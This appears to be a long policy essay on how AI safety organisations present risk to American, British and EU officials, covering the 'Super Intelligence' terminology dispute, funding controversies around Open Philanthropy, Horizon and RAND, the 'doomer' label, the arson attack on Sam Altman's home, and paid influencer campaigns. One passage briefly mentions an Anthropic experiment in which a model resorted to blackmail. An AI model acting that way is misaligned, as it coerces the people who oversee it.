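An adviser can no longer assume that an American official who says "super intelligence" means anything beyond ordinary AI. Someone at a federal agency might think a proposal to ban superintelligence would ban the agency's own chatbot. A November VOA article, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, uses "SI" for military software and then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on losing control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans. Advisers can avoid this confusion by describing the system they mean. For example, according to Landes, the pause in a bill by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would apply to any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, until a federal review process was running.

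The definition may change again, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one for Congress. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, that could change which products existing AI laws cover, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Organisations that want to regulate or ban superintelligence have an interest in the new definition.

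Using the term "Super Intelligence" has become a sign of political loyalty. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he said that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his phrase mandatory. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, answered that he would "immediately disregard" anything said by anyone who backed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. Arnold & Porter point out that the order puts no duty on private organisations. In a note for several offices, these organisations could follow VOA's example and explain once that "SI" is the administration's name for AI.

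### Does mild language still buy access?

Nobody seems to have measured whether candid advisers get more or fewer meetings now that officials raise the risks themselves. In Congress, the case for softening the message looks weaker than it did in 2023. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a House hearing on China that AI from either country "should not be released until we know it's safe". Witnesses gain little by being vaguer than the lawmakers questioning them, and a soothing answer about the worst case can leave those lawmakers less worried than before they asked. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, complains that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did this at a congressional hearing, where he said many helpful things but repeatedly "pulled back from the brink". The blogger only inferred that Clark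 privately thought the situation was worse.

In Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and rejected "anything to control or stifle" it, according to VOA. An adviser can say "superintelligence" to White House officials without embarrassment, but asking for a compulsory law may still end the meeting. Describing the danger more softly wouldn't help, because the officials object to the remedy. Bessent's agenda offers a better starting point. Staff could explain which tests would show that people were losing control of a model, and what each government should tell the other when a model failed one.

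Policy organisations should be careful about what they credit the administration with. Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Policy organisations can attribute the claim to Bessent.

Some Democrats have changed their positions quickly. At the April roundtable, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran. By late November she was sharing Wang's essay and calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Landes reports that her party had just won both chambers. In 2025 Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026. A few members' proposals don't prove him wrong, since the Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee.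 However, if voters and aides come to see the ban as a Democratic policy, Republicans may react to it as Leicht described. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw support for such bans in both parties, so it isn't settled whether the ban will be seen that way.

An organisation can keep its estimate of the danger separate from its support for a bill. For example, it can tell members of both parties that it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe without endorsing Sanders's proposal. A Republican who dislikes Sanders can still ask what else would help.

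### Britain and the European Union

The same vocabulary is less partisan in Britain. According to Leicht, Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded the AI Safety Institute after repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. Labour later renamed it but kept its work on loss of control, and MPs from several parties backed the amendment on emergency shutdowns. A British adviser can therefore quote Sunak to a Conservative and Peter Kyle to a Labour MP in support of the same concern. In Washington, the American institute became a target partly because it was founded under Biden.

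ControlAI's success in Westminster may not carry over to Congress, partly because policy organisations need to ask the two governments for different things. Most of the leading developers are American, so a British official who accepts the danger will ask what a British law could do about it. The answer is more likely to involve access to models for testing, domestic emergency powers and pressure for an international agreement.

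In Brussels the argument is mostly about a law that already exists, the AI Act. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a 2023 speech, so a Commission official can hardly treat the word "extinction" as fringe. Leicht nevertheless counts pressing for the fullest possible enforcement of Europe's safety rules as a poisoned win, because opponents could blame the safety movement for every unpopular effect. His reasoning is mainly about American politics, so an organisation that works only in Brussels, with officials who have to enforce the Act anyway, has less reason to follow it. An organisation that works in both capitals has to expect American officials to read its European submissions, so it can't tell the Commission that voluntary promises are worthless and then praise them in Washington.

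### One assessment for several readers

The staff could first list what must stay the same in every version of their note, including the 10% estimate, their definition of catastrophe, the fact that many experts disagree, and the request for a regulator who can block unsafe models. They would then choose an opening for each reader.

| Reader | A possible opening | A claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Republican focused on China | An American company that loses control of its own model could do as much damage as a foreign attack. | Testing will never slow an American company down. |
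| Democrat wary of technology companies | At present, companies largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. | The main purpose of the law is to slow the industry down. |
| White House official | The accord asks for outside auditors, and a common test would show whether the safeguards work. | Voluntary audits are enough. |
| British minister's adviser | The AI Security Institute could test models earlier if developers had to give it access. | Britain can remove the danger by itself. |

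The openings are all compatible, but the first two claims to avoid contradict each other. Staff would be tempted to make each claim in the meeting where it pleases the listener. If a Republican aide and a Democratic aide compared notes, both would conclude that the staff say whatever works. A colleague who attended neither meeting could catch this by reading all the versions side by side before anyone sends them.

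The Republican's note also has to mention the power to block a release, or she may hear about it from an industry lobbyist, who will describe it less favourably. If the staff revise their estimate from 10% to 5%, they should tell everyone who received the old figure, including those who found it more useful.

The White House note is the hardest to keep consistent, because its reader has just helped arrange a voluntary accord and would like to hear that it is enough. The staff could write: "We support the accord and would like to help make its audits work. We also want a law, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise."

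## Managing ties to funders, campaigners and the doomer label

An official who receives the think tank's two-page note may ask an aide who paid for it before she reads past the first paragraph. This isn't unreasonable, because people who pay for research often want something, and her aide can find the funder in five minutes, while checking a 10% estimate would take her more than an afternoon. But she can't judge whether the note is right from the funder's name. She may also associate the staff with people they have never met, because the same foundation may support protesters who talk about extinction in a very different tone.

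People inside the field understand the suspicion. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey of 17 AI safety experts. One of them, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Policy organisations respond to such doubts by trying to keep a real or apparent distance from funders, movements or claims that could damage their reputation.

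### How "doomer" became a political weapon

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Calling someone a doomer only accuses them of being gloomy, but the label became more useful in politics once people linked it to funding. In February 2024 Politico ran the headline "AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying", and Senator Ted Cruz cited the article that September in a letter to RAND.

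David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, brought the argument into the White House. He wrote a widely discussed post in August 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Three months later he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*), his term for a network of groups funded by rich supporters of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways of doing the most good. His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

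As evidence, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. That gap could have many causes, and the polling doesn't show that donors created it. Most of the donors' money also went to things other than swaying the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors spent the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and campaigns aimed at the public are recent. If donors were paying to frighten Americans about extinction, they had little success, since that theme came last in Seismic's survey. Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim, that a few people provide much of the money, is harder to dispute.

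The label soon covered more people. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was equating calls for better safety infrastructure with deliberately abandoning the AI race. Super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump now call the whole AI safety community "doomers". An organisation that has never printed the word "extinction" can therefore still earn the label by asking for a testing law or taking a grant from a foundation these critics oppose.

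### Politico's story and the replies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Each of Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation in the Senate, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would turn Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would bind companies immediately.

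Lazzaro called this influence covert, though a 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains fellows and places them in government offices and think tanks, also had a public web page introducing them by mid-2024. But listing fellows online isn't the same as telling constituents in a meeting who pays the fellow's salary.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics a month after the story, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had set up the fellowship and given it almost $3 million for its 2022 class, but Zwetsloot said the relationship had been hands-off from the start. Horizon took no policy positions, and fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. One fellow had helped run the government's free COVID test programme.

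His answer deals with instructions from the donor, but a programme that gives no instructions can still mostly choose people who share its founders' worries. Zwetsloot said Horizon wanted fellows with a variety of perspectives. A published count of what fellows had worked on would be better evidence.

That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts, but a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, according to Cruz's letter, an unfriendly source.

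Open Philanthropy defended itself against Sacks two years later. A spokesperson told Roytburg that much of the foundation's work promotes scientific progress, that leaders across the political spectrum see unprecedented risks in AI, and that the foundation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. This is a fair answer to the charge of hating technology, but it doesn't address how much of the field depends on one foundation.

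Politicians drew on the reporting for years. Within weeks, the House science committee expressed concern in a letter about RAND's influence on the government's AI testing work, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). Cruz went much further in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in the previous year, and that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, sat on Horizon's board. The executive order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee a few weeks earlier. Cruz connected all of this to what he called a government campaign to censor social media.

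Some of the connections he drew were wrong. He described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it isn't. He also listed Matheny as a current member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Anthropic has said Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Resigning was the right thing to do, but a senator was still citing the tie nine months later.

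The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) returned to the subject in April 2026. While serving in Biden's White House, Matheny had recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. The centre received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports that Anthropic later supported. He replied that he had obeyed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The government had reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. The article accepts that donors often choose people who already agree with them, and that the ties don't show anyone was following orders.

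In 2025 Moskovitz moved his personal stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it himself, but the charity has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so critics can still point to an interest.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Open Philanthropy disclosed its grants to RAND in unusual detail. In 2023 it announced a grant of $5.5 million, named the employee who had recommended it, and listed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A further $10.5 million followed that October, the month Biden signed his executive order on AI, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a record published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

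Disclosure protects an organisation from the charge of hiding something, but not from the charge of being bought. It makes the second charge easier to write, since critics can cite the disclosures, as Cruz's footnotes do with Open Philanthropy's own grant pages. Disclosure is still worthwhile, because an organisation caught hiding the money would be in far more trouble. But disclosure only on the funder's website is not enough. The think-tank staff could put one line at the foot of their note: "Most of our AI work is paid for by one foundation, which also funds groups that campaign for stricter laws than we propose."

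An organisation that declares editorial independence goes further by stating what the funder can't do. Horizon has a written policy of refusing money from donors who want its fellowship to produce particular policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy made its gifts to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion, so it didn't formally choose the studies. Such arrangements protect researchers from a donor who dislikes a draft, but they do less to stop staff from avoiding conclusions they expect the donor to dislike. Outsiders can't tell from a policy document whether that happens. Disclaimers in contract research have the same weakness.

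Having more donors should help, but the number alone can mislead officials. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, 11 grantmakers gave Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of it, about 39%. The next two largest donors, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them. Both manage accounts for other donors, whose names needn't appear in the filings.

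Open Philanthropy has tried to broaden the pool of funders by advising other rich people on where to give. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendation, but most of that went to global health, so it does little to spread the funding of AI policy. RAND kept taking the foundation's money, including $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy also records a $6 million gift to RAND's technology and security centre.

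An organisation is independent in practice if its staff can publish something the main funder dislikes and still have jobs the following year. One donor who pays five years' costs in advance may leave staff freer than ten like-minded donors who each decide every year whether to renew. The most convincing evidence of independence is a case in which the organisation contradicted its funder. If there is no such case after several years, its managers should ask why, even if the organisation has published an independence policy.

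### New names, separate bodies and unlikely allies

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), a communications director who joined in summer 2024 had made reviewing the foundation's public image one of their first priorities, and the new name was meant to suit an organisation that works with many donors. This explanation is more believable than the idea that the foundation was trying to escape criticism, although the change looked that way because Sacks had attacked it earlier that month. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that its mission was the same.

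A new name can stop people from confusing an organisation with something it no longer is, but it can't change a record that journalists already know. Five months later, the Washington Examiner used the old name throughout its article and mentioned the new one near the end. If only the name changes, critics may also treat this as further evidence of concealment.

Separating research from lobbying is more workable, because each can have its own staff, budget and board. A think tank can then tell an official that it will give her the same analysis whichever way she votes. RAND's role in the executive order shows how the two can overlap. Testifying about six recommendations is ordinary research work, but supplying text for the order that adopts them comes close to writing policy, even if the White House asked for help.

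Politicians may not recognise the separation even when it is real. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the reaction to a draft federal AI bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in mid-2026. The bill would have written the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First network of political committees, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht openly liked the bill, but even someone who hated it can see the problem such advertisements create for a research group that had no part in the campaign, when its staff visit a congressional office the next week and say they work on AI safety.

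Careful organisations also choose who signs beside them. The Future of Life Institute recently recruited Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders for a declaration on AI policy, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. That range of signatories makes it hard to call the declaration a Democratic project or a plot by effective altruists. But The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. An official who asks Bannon's office about loss of control may get an answer the institute wouldn't give. Leicht sees a related weakness in the broad alliance that defeated a proposed ban on state AI laws. Its members could agree on what to oppose, but most would never accept giving up state laws in exchange for narrow safety rules.

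Finally, an organisation can publicly break with someone. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. According to Transformer, it parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI companies' labs the "proper reaction" to their race. The center said such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. Officials can take the center's disapproval seriously because it gave up an experienced communicator, but the break couldn't erase the clips or the fact that it had hired him.

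### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server. Police also arrested two people for shooting at the house within the next 48 hours, but they were reportedly unconnected to him.

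PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned it, while many of the people celebrating it on Reddit and Instagram came from outside the field. Industry figures, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

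Lehane's accusation is serious, and it could be true even though his company has an interest in it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a super PAC network that campaigns against AI regulation, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, so officials should want more evidence than Lehane's word. A message that everyone may soon die is very likely to reach an unstable or violent person eventually. But a very large number of people have heard it, and one arrest isn't enough to establish whether the message, the man's own state of mind or a wider anger at rich executives mattered most. Transformer points to climate activists, who have talked for decades about threats to human existence without much violence against oil executives. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because few of those activists claim that a handful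 of named companies could kill everyone within years.

PauseAI's statement protected it from the charge that it approved of the attack, but could do little about the 34 messages. Almost any group would condemn an attack afterwards, so an official learns more from what a group did beforehand. The Center for AI Safety was in a better position by that standard because it had already dismissed someone over violent language. A group that runs a public forum can prepare similarly by writing down what it will remove, enforcing that rule, and deciding in advance when to contact the police.

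If organisations responded to the attack by no longer mentioning extinction in public, they would leave the subject to people with fewer scruples. Transformer's article argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. A campaigner who describes a deadly danger should also describe a lawful response in the same speech, because "These companies will kill your children" is much more dangerous without a sentence about writing to a legislator. A think tank should check whether its campaigning partners do this.

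### Paid influencers and concentrated money

Groups that once avoided the public now pay people to reach it. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, asked participating creators to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society.

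Paying for attention is normal in politics, and the creators don't all repeat a script. Hank Green, who did a paid post with ControlAI for SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's "silly" to expect AI to kill us. The videos also have to compete for clicks. ControlAI backed one called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, rescued a failing video on an Anthropic experiment by changing "blackmail" in its title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. The video reached 10 million views.

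This causes trouble for the same groups' less public work. An MP who has just had a sober briefing from ControlAI may search for it and find the 17-second trick. If constituents' emails persuade her that voters care, a lobbyist can tell her that the campaign paid to create that concern. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called such efforts "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". A briefer should tell the MP about the sponsored videos before a lobbyist does.

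Funding for AI safety may soon be much larger. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and to spend some of the money on AI safety. Only a few organisations in Washington could take it now. He thinks concentrating the money in them would help opponents, who can raise money and run advertisements against a small cluster of similar groups, and can cancel the effect of its spending without matching it.

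Leicht's example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First supported Alex Bores, an AI safety advocate, and Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million, but Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. According to Leicht, congressional leaders have since encouraged members not to take positions on AI. If he is right, the campaign spending made politicians more afraid of the subject than talk of extinction had.

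Leicht wants many separate organisations and political committees that disagree with one another and can each talk to a different kind of politician. That would help a Republican who can't be seen with groups close to the Democrats. It would do less against Weiss-Blatt's charge, because she already counts hundreds of groups and objects that a few donors fund them. Ten new groups funded by the same few hundred employees of one company would only add ten names to her map. The groups would have to be free to take positions their donors dislike, including positions that would cost those donors' company money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, says there is a real risk that many people in AI safety are too "cozy" with the companies to propose such things.

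### Do campaigners help or hurt moderate groups?

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates. The effect can be positive, if moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if outsiders judge the whole movement by its extremists. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate organisations in the American civil rights movement received more outside money as radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the groups they could talk to.

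Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments, published in 2022, on the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased this support, but radical demands did not. The same moderate group seemed less extreme when compared with one that used radical tactics. A later British survey followed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate protest group, blocked a motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

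None of this research concerns AI, and it covered donors and the public, not officials. It also doesn't fit AI campaigners well. ControlAI makes a radical demand, a ban on superintelligence, but pursues it with emails, meetings and printed handouts. In the experiments, that combination did not help moderates. Nobody should wish for radical tactics instead, and after the attack on Altman's house OpenAI blamed "doomers" in general, which is closer to the negative effect on moderates.

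The contrast works only if people can tell the groups apart. In Westminster, an MP who has met both ControlAI and a cautious think tank can see that ControlAI wants a ban and the think tank wants tests. In Washington, opponents call both kinds of group "doomers" and trace them to the same funders, so a legislator may never compare their proposals. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI and civil rights, says that policymakers now treat AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against. Leicht warns that a badly run popular movement could waste the field's best assets, which are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that whoever turns up with organised voters will shape the result.

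Campaigners can bring a subject to a legislator's attention when a think tank could not, but the think tank can then lose her trust by seeming to belong to the campaign. Its staff can reduce that risk by stating the difference themselves: "ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. We don't, because we think testing can tell us when to stop." They can say this only if it is true. If they privately want the ban too, they would be using the campaigners to make themselves look moderate, and the legislator could fairly complain if she found out.
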